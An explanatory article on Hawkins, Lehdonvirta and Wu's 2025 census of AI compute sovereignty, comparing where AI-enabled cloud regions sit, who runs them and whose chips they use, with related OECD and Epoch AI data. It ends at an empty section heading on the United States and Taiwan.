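# Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's 2025 measurement of national AI compute sovereignty

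## What the study asked and how it counted

Compute sovereignty is a country's control over the computing power it depends on for artificial intelligence. The term has become common in government and industry, but it has several meanings. A country may host a large AI data centre that a foreign company owns and that uses chips sold by a company from a third country. Whether the host country counts as sovereign depends on whether one looks at the data centre's location, its owner or its chip supplier.

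In June 2025, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, three researchers with ties to the Oxford Internet Institute at the University of Oxford, posted *AI Compute Sovereignty* on the research repository SSRN. They asked what compute sovereignty is and who has it. They listed the places where nine cloud companies rent out AI chips, and for each place they looked separately at the country it is in, the nationality of the company that runs it and the nationality of the company that sold the chips.

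Zoe Jay Hawkins co-founded the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank, and was a research associate in Oxford from November 2024 to October 2025. Hawkins's Oxford Internet Institute page also lists earlier jobs as an adviser to Australia's communications minister and on Amazon's international public policy team. Vili Lehdonvirta is a professor at Oxford and at Aalto University in Finland, and Boxi Wu is a doctoral researcher in Oxford. Their joint work is part of an Oxford Internet Institute project on who owns the largest cloud infrastructure, where it is located and how governments try to influence its spread.

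### Compute, chips and clouds

AI compute means the specialised computing resources used to train and run AI models. To train a model, a program works through a huge body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question in a chatbot. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic on a vast scale, which ordinary processors do slowly, so developers use accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market led by the US company Nvidia. Other accelerators include Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Huawei's Ascend.

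Training a leading model takes many accelerator chips at once. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), mentioned hundreds or even thousands. Two years later, *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) cited a single data centre with 100,000, the Colossus site of Elon Musk's company xAI. Inference can run on older and weaker chips, but it is more sensitive to distance. A voice assistant becomes irritating if every request has to cross an ocean, while developers can usually send a training job abroad without losing much performance.

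Three kinds of organisation run accelerators on a large scale. Governments fund scientific supercomputers, companies such as Meta build private clusters mostly for their own work, and public cloud providers rent out computing on demand. "Public" here means open to any paying customer, not state-owned. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu studied the public cloud, partly because academics and small firms can use it and partly because much of the development of leading models takes place on the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* also gives a practical reason, which is that the public cloud is easier to observe. A company that rents out chips has to tell customers what it has and where, while the owner of a private cluster does not.

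### Why governments took an interest

The compute used to train the most advanced models had been doubling roughly every six months when the study was written. Demand for inference was also rising, because newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer. Hawkins and colleagues quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in 2025 that the world needed "easily 100 times more" computation than the company had thought a year before. Huang sells the chips, so his figure deserves some caution. But governments were hearing the same message from many sides and began to worry whether their own firms, researchers and public agencies would get enough compute.

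A separate line of thought, called compute governance, concerned regulation. Data and algorithms are hard to see and easy to move, whereas a data centre full of accelerators is a large physical object that draws megawatts of power. A regulator could therefore require checks when a developer's data and code arrive at the data centre, and block training until the developer passed them. But a state can do this reliably only where it has jurisdiction, which in practice means on its own territory. Lehdonvirta told TIME in 2024 that a government can enforce compliance if the infrastructure that trains or runs the AI is on its soil. A country that has no major AI developer, and whose market is too small to dictate terms as the European Union can, might have no other way to regulate AI.

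In 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and other governments could see that their own access to compute might depend on US decisions. Hawkins and colleagues write that almost all western democracies have since adopted policies to gain more autonomy over computing resources, including subsidies to bring parts of the supply chain home.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu take "sovereignty" broadly to mean a government's supreme authority within a territory, and they note that its application to digital technology has been contested since the internet debates of the 1990s. Autocratic governments used the term to argue that states should run the internet. Western democracies later used it to mean strategic autonomy, or freedom from interference by foreign governments. Authority within a territory fits the location of a data centre better than the ownership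 of a company or the origin of a chip. Those two raise concerns about dependence on outsiders, which a measure of territorial authority does not necessarily capture.

### The census of October 2023

The 2025 study grew out of a count the same authors made in October 2023. Lehdonvirta and colleagues went through the websites and customer interfaces of three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent), and listed every cloud region each company offered. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres in one area, which the provider offers as a single location and names after a nearby city. Customers must choose the region where their work will run. Some regions offer powerful accelerators, some offer weak ones and some offer none.

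The list covered 187 regions in 39 countries. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu recorded whether each region offered each of five Nvidia chips. The H100, from 2023, was then the most powerful GPU for common training work. The A100 dated from 2020 and the V100 from 2017. The other two, the H800 and A800, were versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to get around US export rules, and no region offered either. The researchers listed Hong Kong separately from mainland China because its legal system is partly separate and the cloud companies themselves make the distinction.

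Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu then grouped countries by the best chip on offer. Countries in the "Compute North" each had at least one region offering the A100 or H100 and could host serious training. Those in the "Compute South" had nothing better than the V100, so their hardware suited inference more than development. All remaining countries formed the "Compute Desert". China and the United States stood apart as the two great powers of compute.

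Between October 2023 and April 2024, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu also interviewed ten experts: five researchers, three people from the large cloud companies and two from policy. They used the interviews to check their method and to find possible explanations for the pattern, but the interviews could not fill the main gaps in the census. For logistical reasons, the census left out custom accelerators such as Google's TPU, and it did not measure how many chips each region held.

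The 2024 paper ended by noting that it had also not considered the nationality of cloud providers. A provider has to obey both the law of the country where its data centre is and the law of its home country, which may apply abroad. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. A map of locations alone would therefore overstate the control of any country whose data centres belong to foreigners, and the paper recommended that future research look at both location and nationality.

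### Three levels of sovereignty

Hawkins and colleagues took up their own recommendation a year later and went one step further, from the companies that run the data centres to those that supply the chips. They divide compute sovereignty into three levels:

- The territorial level is how much AI compute a country has on its territory.
- The provider level is the nationality of the companies that own the AI data centres.
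- The accelerator level is the nationality of the vendors whose chips power those data centres.

At the provider level, a country is most sovereign when the data centres on its territory also have domestic owners. But cloud companies often lease space in buildings owned by specialist landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty. Saari and Wu cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies take up 70 to 75 percent of the capacity such landlords have built. A customer-facing website shows who offers the region but gives little information about who owns the building, so the census records the cloud provider's nationality. That is arguably the more useful fact, because the provider controls the chips and answers to its home government.

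The accelerator level likewise depends on the home country of the company that sells the chip, so a chip that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan counts as American. The study has no separate level for fabrication, which the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu say that which of the three levels matters most depends on a government's goals and circumstances, and that each choice has drawbacks. A government that attracts data centres to its territory makes its supply of compute more secure, but the data centres use energy, water and land.

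### The count behind the 2025 paper

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu reused the method of the 2023 census. They kept its six American and Chinese companies and added three from Europe: Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. According to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted, they read the nine providers' customer websites to see what each offered at the end of 2024.

The authors picked three companies each from the United States, China and Europe, which are regions that together account for 78 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports from the paper. They included the European companies, which are small by world standards, because they have a "non-negligible role in their region" and because European governments want to support them. The nine companies together hold about 70 percent of the global public cloud market. Most of that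 share probably belongs to the three American companies, since Saari and Wu cite an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took around two-thirds of global cloud spending in 2023.

Because all nine companies come from the United States, China or Europe, the provider-level data cannot show a domestic owner for a country such as India, Japan or Brazil, whatever its own cloud companies have built. The census includes a modest European provider but no Indian provider of the same size. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu acknowledge that local providers outside the census may add meaningfully to their home markets.

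Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu noted which types of accelerator a customer could rent in every region of every provider. They called for a broader list of chips than in 2023, because a list of only Nvidia chips would have allowed only one answer at the accelerator level. The published results include at least some rivals' chips, since the NZ Herald story mentions three Chinese-run sites abroad that do not use Nvidia chips. A region with at least one type of accelerator counts as AI-enabled; newspapers have called such regions "AI hubs". They found 225 regions, of which 132 were AI-enabled.

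They then sorted the hardware into training-relevant and inference-relevant, as before, and added up the regions in each country. If two companies each had a region near the same city, they counted both. The 2025 census covers more companies and more kinds of chip than the earlier one, so a country's total could be higher in 2025 even if no one had built anything new there.

Deciding which chips count as training chips and which as inference chips takes judgement. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out the method for the OECD in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, and the OECD has since automated it. The OECD's version has a middle tier for chips that can adapt an existing model but not train a large one from scratch, and it puts the V100 there. Google's TPU v3 appears in both the top and middle tiers. The top tier also runs from Nvidia's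 A100, released in 2020, to its much newer B300, so a place that offers only the A100 gets the same grade as one that offers the B300.

### A worked example

An invented country has four cloud regions, three run by an American company and one by a Chinese company. Two of the four offer accelerators, and the table sorts them by the distinction the authors drew in 2023.

| Region | Provider | Accelerators on offer | Status |
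|---|---|---|---|
| North | American | Nvidia H100 and V100 | AI-enabled, training-relevant |
| South | American | None | Not AI-enabled |
| East | American | None | Not AI-enabled |
| West | Chinese | Nvidia V100 | AI-enabled, inference-relevant |

At the territorial level, the country has two AI-enabled regions, and North alone places it among the countries that can host training. At the provider level, it has one American region, one Chinese region and no domestic one. This count excludes South and East, so it doesn't reflect the American company's lead in ordinary cloud computing. At the accelerator level, both regions are American because Nvidia sold the chips in both. A minister could truthfully say that the country hosts compute fit for training, that it has spread its risk between two powers, or that it depends entirely on the United States.

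The census records whether a type of chip is on offer in a region, but not how many chips there are. Its results would be the same if North contained 20,000 H100s and West contained 50 V100s, or if those numbers were reversed. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu would have liked to know the quantities, but cloud companies treat them as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts interviewed for the earlier paper was willing or able to give a figure. The OECD's automated version, which queries the providers' systems directly, doesn't count chips either.

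## Which countries host AI compute

A list of places without quantities is most useful at the territorial level, because that level concerns where a state's law applies. A state can set conditions on what runs on the chips it hosts. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that all states, large and small, have this power on their own soil, whereas other states may contest attempts to enforce a law abroad. A host that allowed training only under its own rules could influence which systems reach the world market.

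The argument also depends on developers staying and complying, which is less certain. Developers can easily move training jobs abroad, so a country that demanded strict audits might lose the work to a less strict neighbour. A host probably has more control over inference, at least for services that have to run close to their users. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare the positions of 47 countries and territories in the AI supply chain and conclude more generally that the presence of an activity on a country's territory does not by itself establish government control. Vietnam, for example, hosts four of the activities they recorded, but Vietnamese firms have a part in only one. Hosting is better understood as a precondition for this kind of regulation than as proof that a government can carry it out.

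### The results

Most countries host none of the 132 AI-enabled regions counted in the 2025 paper. The regions are in 33 countries, ITPro reports. In 24 of those countries, customers could rent training-relevant chips, and in the other nine, only inference-relevant ones. The European Union had 27 of the regions, the United States 26, China 22 and the rest of the world 57. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

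Published accounts differ slightly on how many countries host AI compute. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* (2025) gives 32, while Deloitte quotes the Oxford Internet Institute as saying 34. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford data, gives 33 and groups Hong Kong with China. Counting Hong Kong separately, as the 2023 census did, would make 34. This may explain part of the difference, but it is a guess and does not account for the 32.

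### Compute North, South and Desert

The division into training and inference countries comes from the 2023 census, which used three labels. Apart from the United States and China, the Compute North consisted of 15 countries and territories with chips fit for serious training. Lehdonvirta and colleagues place all except India in the Global North. The Compute South had 13 members, whose chips were better suited to inference, and all except Switzerland were in the Global South.

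All other countries were in the Compute Desert, including every low-income country. Nine Desert countries had cloud regions, but none with GPUs. Several of these nine were rich, including Belgium, Finland, Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues tie each label to a kind of regulatory power. A Compute North government can intervene when a developer sends a model to a local data centre for training. A Compute South government can decide which finished systems may run locally, but it has little say over how developers build them. A Desert country depends on services that others build and run abroad. A rich Desert country may be able to pay for a state-owned supercomputer or use its diplomatic influence with a country that hosts compute, but a poor one has few such options.

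The labels understate how concentrated the best chips were. In October 2023 customers could rent the H100 only in eight American regions and one Dutch region. China had 27 GPU-enabled regions and the United States had 22, but only nine of the Chinese regions offered the A100, compared with 18 of the American ones. US export controls explain much of this gap, but not why most other countries also had older chips.

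The ten experts interviewed for the study suggested two other causes. New chips may reach the United States first, where Nvidia has its strongest distribution network, and spread from there. Or cloud companies may have put their largest training clusters in the United States because the first big AI developers were there, and then had little reason to duplicate them elsewhere, since developers in other countries could send their training jobs to America. The gaps should close over time if the cause is slow distribution, but they may last if it is America's early lead and economies of scale at large sites.

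### What changed between the two counts

A comparison of the two censuses ought to help decide between these explanations, but it has to allow for the changes in method.

| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies covered | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| AI-enabled regions | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with any | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with training-relevant chips | 17 | 24 |
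| Countries with inference-relevant chips only | 13 | 9 |
| AI-enabled regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| AI-enabled regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| AI-enabled regions in the EU | 11 | 27 |

Compute appears to have spread. Seven more countries had training-relevant chips, and the United States and China's combined share of AI-enabled regions fell from 49 percent to 36 percent.

The three added European companies account for little of this increase. According to TechRepublic, European companies ran only six AI-enabled regions worldwide. The count for the original six companies therefore rose from 101 regions to 126, and their count within the EU rose from 11 to at least 21. Including more kinds of chips could account for much more of the increase, since the first census would have missed any region that offered only TPUs or other non-Nvidia accelerators.

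The falls are harder to explain, because counting more companies and chips can only add regions. Yet China's count fell by five, and Argentina, Chile and Peru, which had one region each in 2023, dropped out. The cloud companies may have closed regions or withdrawn accelerators there, or the researchers may have stopped counting some older chips. If China's 2024 figure includes Hong Kong, the fall is larger, because the earlier census counted Hong Kong's three GPU-enabled regions separately. The table therefore doesn't establish that the United States gained four AI sites while China lost five, and the evidence for wider distribution is suggestive at best.

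### Counting regions and measuring capacity

The United States, China and the EU have roughly the same number of regions, but their estimated capacity differs greatly. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, added up the performance of the large GPU clusters it knew of in May 2025. The United States had about three-quarters of the total and China 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

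These shares come from a dataset of about 500 systems, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI estimated that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025, though it believed the overall distribution was still broadly representative. But information about Chinese systems is especially scarce, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI no longer maintains the dataset.

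In October 2026, Epoch AI reached a similar result from different evidence, using customs records to work out where AI chips had gone. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the computing power added since 2022 and China has about 10 percent, including the chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that the method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so their export appears in customs records. The same report gives the United States 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, which would mean its lead is still growing.

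Customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all Chinese compute. If China's 10 percent share excludes all of these chips, including them would raise it to roughly 15 percent, still far below the American share. A count of cloud regions would probably miss them too. One expert interviewed for the 2024 paper expected smuggled chips to end up in private clusters, because a public cloud company that openly evaded the export controls could lose access to Nvidia's other products.

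The region count is far less accurate for the United States than for China. China had 17 percent of AI-enabled regions, and 何 puts its share of the world's AI chips at about 18 percent. Its share of computing power is lower because many of its chips are weaker. The United States had 20 percent of the regions but has more than 70 percent of the computing power.

Part of the reason is that sites differ enormously in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but a count of sites would treat them as equal. The other part is that Epoch AI tries to include all AI chips, whoever owns them, while Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu looked only at what nine companies rent to the public. Their census leaves out Meta and Oracle, two of the five American companies that held an estimated 71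 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The limited coverage can put a country in the wrong category. Finland had one cloud region in 2023 and no GPUs in it, which placed the country in the Compute Desert. But Finland also had LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani with 11,912 AMD GPUs, which it shares with other European governments. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention LUMI and think a machine of that size could be a serious alternative to the commercial cloud for AI development. Because LUMI is in Finland, the territorial argument applies to it as much as to any Amazon data centre.

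The United Arab Emirates was also a Desert country, with three cloud regions and no GPUs on offer. By 2025 Epoch AI was listing plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and run with American partners. One gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, was for OpenAI. The census would miss such a campus, even if it were among the largest in the world, unless one of the nine companies rented out accelerators there to ordinary customers.

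Lehdonvirta and colleagues recognized that the missing chip quantities were a weakness, but argued that the numbers would probably strengthen the pattern if cloud companies released them. The experts they interviewed generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more chips of any given type than a foreign region with the same type. Some regions had so few chips that only a handful of customers could use them at once, or that a large model would take too long to train. Chinese regions might have extra V100s to make up for the chip's lower performance.

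The experts were right that advanced compute is concentrated in the United States. Conventional supercomputers show the same effect, with capacity more concentrated than the number of machines. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 86 percent of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025 but 97 percent of their combined capacity. The reply works less well for the rivalry between the United States and China. China was slightly ahead in number of regions in 2023 but is far behind in capacity, so measuring capacity reverses their ranking.

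The region count shows whether a customer can rent a given kind of chip under a given country's law, which is useful to a university that is not allowed to send its data abroad. But it is a poor guide to bargaining power, because a government with 50 A100s on its territory can impose any audit it likes with hardly any effect on the large developers.

### The OECD's version

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has adopted the method for official use. Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote the October 2025 working paper with Celine Caira and Lucia Russo. It describes counting the cloud regions of nine companies, the same number as in the SSRN paper, and uses the 2023 census as a pilot. According to the OECD, 13 member countries in the pilot hosted compute suitable for training, and four more hosted compute suitable only for inference. The other 21 of the 38 members had no public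 cloud AI compute from the companies in the sample.

The pilot data in the OECD paper are from 2023, so readers can easily mistake old results for new ones. OODA Loop, a technology and security website, cited the paper when it reported that the United States and China host nearly half of all AI-ready cloud regions. That matches the October 2023 share of 49 percent. By the end of 2024 the share was 36 percent, measured with the changes in method described above.

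The OECD has since built an automated version that counts availability zones instead of regions. A zone is the smallest location a customer can choose through a provider's interface. A region contains one or more zones, and a zone may contain several data centres. If a region has three zones and only one offers the H100, the older method counts one training-relevant region, while the new one counts one zone in the top category and two in lower categories. This is more precise, but a country's total now depends partly on how finely each company divides its regions.

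The OECD grades chips in four tiers, from tier 1 for chips that can train models to tier 4 for chips that are no use for AI. Each zone gets the grade of its best chip, and zones without GPUs form a separate category. The OECD then calculates the share of a country's zones in each tier. A country whose only zone offers the A100 would therefore score 100 percent in tier 1, ahead of a country with many more zones, some of them in lower tiers.

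The automated version covers seven companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. Baidu is new, while Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud are missing. Huawei's absence matters because none of its own AI chips appear in the OECD's list of graded models. The OECD plans to add Huawei, Oracle and the American AI cloud company CoreWeave. It also hopes to add data on energy use and data centre capacity, which would partly make up for the lack of data on chip quantities.

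The OECD intended the working paper's data to feed into its AI Index, a set of measures for comparing national AI policies and capabilities. The Index was published in February 2026 and has 28 indicators, according to its foreword (OECD, 2026). The foreword does not list them, so it does not show whether the compute count is included.

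## Who owns the data centres and who supplies the chips

A country rarely has exclusive authority over the compute on its soil, because international law recognises two bases for jurisdiction, which Richardson, Yi and colleagues describe in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026). The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle extends its jurisdiction to its own citizens and companies wherever they are.

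### Laws that follow the company

The Cloud Act serves American law enforcement, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives American intelligence agencies a similar reach. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to assist state intelligence work, including abroad, as Tech Policy Press explains. The Chinese law's reach in practice is less certain. In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025) say only that observers think its effects are comparable.

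These laws concern access to data. A home government may also be able to stop its cloud companies from serving a particular customer or country, for instance through sanctions. Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider a complete and lasting cut-off very unlikely, but they cite a brief, accidental outage at one Amazon data centre in Virginia in December 2021 as an indication of the possible effects. It stopped robot vacuum cleaners, banking apps and warehouses across the eastern United States.

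A third possible use is AI regulation, since a government could require its cloud companies to check on AI developers that use their data centres, both abroad and at home. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments involved, so a legal claim doesn't guarantee control.

### Who runs the 132 regions

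TechRepublic reports that of the 132 AI-enabled regions in the 2025 paper, US companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 regions were in the United States, so US companies ran at least 61 elsewhere, even if they ran every region there. By the same reasoning, Chinese companies ran at least 17 outside China. European companies ran only six regions anywhere, so non-European companies ran at least 21 of the EU's 27.

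Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries host a domestically owned data centre, which is the study's strict test, according to a passage that ITPro quotes. At most 26 regions in the United States, 22 in China and six in Europe, 54 in total, could have a domestic owner. The other 78, or 59 percent, must belong to companies from outside the host country.

The choice of the nine providers largely determines which countries can pass. The census includes three European companies, so probably no more than three European countries can pass, unless the paper counts a French company's data centre in Germany as domestic. The test also appears lenient, since one domestically owned region seems to be enough to pass, even if American companies run most of the country's compute.

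### Why some countries host American clouds and others Chinese ones

Outside the United States and China, a country's cloud may be entirely American, entirely Chinese or a mixture. To find out why, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the October 2023 census, counting availability zones with or without AI chips. They found 316 zones in 37 third countries and territories, 219 belonging to American companies and 97 to Chinese ones. Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan had only American zones, Malaysia and Thailand had only Chinese ones, and Singapore and Indonesia had both.

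The article compares three explanations for where American and Chinese cloud companies build data centres. The companies may follow trade and build where they and their customers from home do business. The United States and China may push their own companies into other countries and keep the rival's out. Or the host governments may choose, using investment rules, subsidies and public contracts to favour the side they trust.

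To separate these explanations, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu used a regression model that estimates the odds that a zone is American rather than Chinese, based on the country's trade with each power, its security ties and its military disputes with either of them since 1990. A shift of one standard deviation towards American imports multiplied the odds by 1.46. The same shift towards security cooperation with the United States multiplied them by 1.35, and a shift towards conflict with the United States multiplied them by 0.67.

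The most important result for the argument is that countries that had clashed with a great power hosted fewer of its clouds. They might have hosted more if the great power used data centres alongside military pressure to dominate weaker countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that trade and the host governments' own choices explain the pattern better than great-power rivalry does. In their clearest example, Taiwan's clouds were all American, although it imports much more from China than from the United States and has no formal American alliance. The Philippines fits less well, since it hosts an Alibaba data centre, with Chinese government backing, despite its maritime disputes with China.

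The case for host-government choice is plausible but far from settled. Conflict could keep a company out without any decision by the host government, because the company may avoid a hostile market or its own government may tell it to. The statistics are also weaker than 316 observations would suggest, since they cover only 37 countries and a company often opens several zones in a country at once. When Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu added a term for each country's peculiarities, the effects of imports, cooperation and conflict kept their direction but were no longer statistically significant. They prefer the simpler model because their data did not meet the assumptions of the larger one.

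### The claim that two countries run 90 percent

In the census, American and Chinese companies ran 126 of 132 regions, or 95 percent. Press reports turned this count into a broader claim. TechRepublic wrote that the United States and China operate over 90 percent of specialised AI data centres, and Deloitte wrote that their companies manage 90 percent of all AI compute. But six of the nine companies in the sample were American or Chinese, and counting regions does not measure how much compute they hold. Deloitte nevertheless uses the remaining 10 percent as the baseline for a forecast that the share of other countries' companies will double by 2030.

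The nine companies' combined share of the global public cloud is uncertain. Hawkins and colleagues put it at about 70 percent, but in an article on weaponised interdependence two months earlier, they had attributed roughly 70 percent to the three American companies alone and much of the rest to the three Chinese ones. The two figures are presumably based on different definitions of the market.

The claim may still be nearly right about capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding China's share of 10 to 15 percent would bring the total to over 80 percent, not counting any smaller American firms.

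### A wider sample of data centres

Richardson and colleagues' dataset can include local operators that the census leaves out, because they did not start from a list of companies. In 2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres, supercomputers or sovereign clouds, and searched by hand where the result was unclear. They reviewed every entry manually and found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They left out the United States because data centres there are plainly under US jurisdiction.

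Most projects don't publish their chip numbers, so Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu used investment as a rough measure of capacity. The table gives each operator group's share in percent. The AI columns cover only projects with reported AI applications.

| Operator | All projects | All investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18 | 48 | 27 | 56 |
| Chinese company | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
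| Domestic company | 10 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Other foreign company | 12 | Negligible | 1 | 0 |
| None identified | 53 | 36 | 48 | 25 |

American companies ran relatively few projects, but these were expensive and account for about three-quarters of investment where the operator is known. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu add the American and Chinese shares to conclude that foreign-operated projects account for about 53 percent of investment outside the United States. This slightly overstates the foreign share, because the Chinese figure includes Chinese companies' data centres in China. The confirmed foreign share within the dataset is between 48 and 53 percent.

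The dataset is broad but covers China poorly. It shows almost no Chinese-operated AI investment, whereas the Oxford census found 39 Chinese-run regions with AI chips. Little information about Chinese data centres is public, and Richardson and colleagues say their Chinese figures are probably too low. They also found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Some of these may belong to local companies left out of the census, which covered only nine providers. Even so, confirmed domestic operators had only 11 percent of investment, so the strict test's main finding doesn't depend entirely on the choice of nine companies.

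Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim jurisdiction over. They take an industry estimate that 54 percent of capacity is on American soil and add the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

Using the 56 percent share for AI projects gives a result of 80 percent. The calculation combines existing capacity with planned investment, which could make the result too high or too low. It also treats every project without a known operator as outside American reach, which makes the result too low if some of those operators are American. The authors present the figure as an initial estimate, and it is best read as "probably well over half".

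### Ownership and day-to-day operation

Both studies identify the nationality of the company in charge, but the company that owns a data centre may not be the one that runs it. Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it runs the facility or provides the cloud service, so both a landlord such as Equinix and a cloud company such as Google qualify. The Oxford census records only the cloud provider.

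Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany is a hard case for either method. Amazon is paying for it, but Deloitte reports that one of the project's stated goals is for EU citizens to lead, operate and secure it. The census would presumably list it as American. Whether that is right depends on whether Amazon could hand over a customer's data if an American court demanded it, because the Cloud Act applies to data under the provider's control. If the European staff could refuse and Amazon had no technical way around them, the court might have little to compel.

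If the parent company cut a country off, the local staff would probably still need its software updates and new chips. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, surveyed sovereignty products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependence rather than remove it.

### American chips in almost every region

A country with its own cloud companies usually still buys its chips abroad. According to Voronoi, only the United States and China have domestic suppliers, and US chipmakers power over 95 percent of the world's AI accelerators. The study counted regions, not chips, so that last claim can't be quite right as worded. It most likely means that over 95 percent of AI-enabled regions, at least 126 of the 132, use chips from American vendors. Coincidentally, American and Chinese companies also run 126 regions.

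If this reading is correct, no more than six regions lacked American chips, so at least 16 of China's 22 regions had them. China still used American chips even though it had its own vendors. The 95 percent figure doesn't measure how much each region depends on American chips. A region that offers both Nvidia and Huawei chips might count towards it even though some of the region's customers could manage without Nvidia.

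The US government can use export controls to require a licence before anyone ships an advanced chip to a given country, and it can refuse the licence or attach conditions. These controls affect even buyers who have no dealings with an American cloud company. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed GPUs in every AI project that disclosed its GPUs. They rank export controls as the United States' most far-reaching tool for influencing AI abroad, ahead of its cloud companies.

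The prospect of being refused chips can also lead buyers to make concessions. TechRepublic reports that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in return for access to Nvidia chips. This looks more like great-power pressure than the free choice that Lehdonvirta and colleagues found in the cloud market. Their theory allows for this difference, because they expect great powers to have more influence over networks that depend on a few physical locations. They suggest testing this on the advanced chip supply chain. The Emirati deal is consistent with their theory, though a single deal is weak evidence.

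Export controls work best before a chip is delivered. Afterwards, the United States may have more influence through the data centre's operator, if that operator is American. Buyers can also look for substitutes. Huawei and other companies are trying to fit Chinese chips into existing African data centres, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

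Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting restricted chips they don't possess. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that trained AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The provider is Japanese and the chips are American, but the customer is Chinese, and none of the three levels covers who the customer is.

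### France at each level

France does well at the territorial level because it hosts data centres of both American and French cloud companies, and French law applies to all of them. At the provider level, a data centre owned by OVHcloud, a French company, passes the strict test, but one owned by Amazon does not.

The French government has tried to increase domestic providers' share of the market. It launched a "sovereign cloud" project in 2009, which never attracted enough customers and closed in 2020. Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to scale, since a national provider can't match the largest companies' spending on efficiency, security and research. France also has a certification scheme that in practice keeps some cloud providers out of certain public-sector work.

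French ownership does not put data beyond the reach of foreign courts. In King v. OVH, a Canadian production order was issued for data that the French company OVH held in the EU. ICLE, a law and economics think tank that opposes stricter European sovereignty rules, cites the case as evidence that "legal sovereignty is not legal immunity". The case weakens the idea that only the owner's home country and the host country matter. Ownership is still relevant, though, because a French-owned company has no American parent that a US court could order to hand over its data.

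At the accelerator level, France depends on foreign suppliers whichever company runs the data centre. OVHcloud rents out Nvidia chips just as Amazon does, and a change in US export rules could affect OVHcloud's next order. Chip supply and data centre ownership can also overlap. Nvidia is one of the backers of a planned €8.5 billion AI data centre in France, along with the Emirati investment firm MGX and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Deloitte. Neither "French" nor "foreign" would describe its ownership well.

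### The United States and Taiwan

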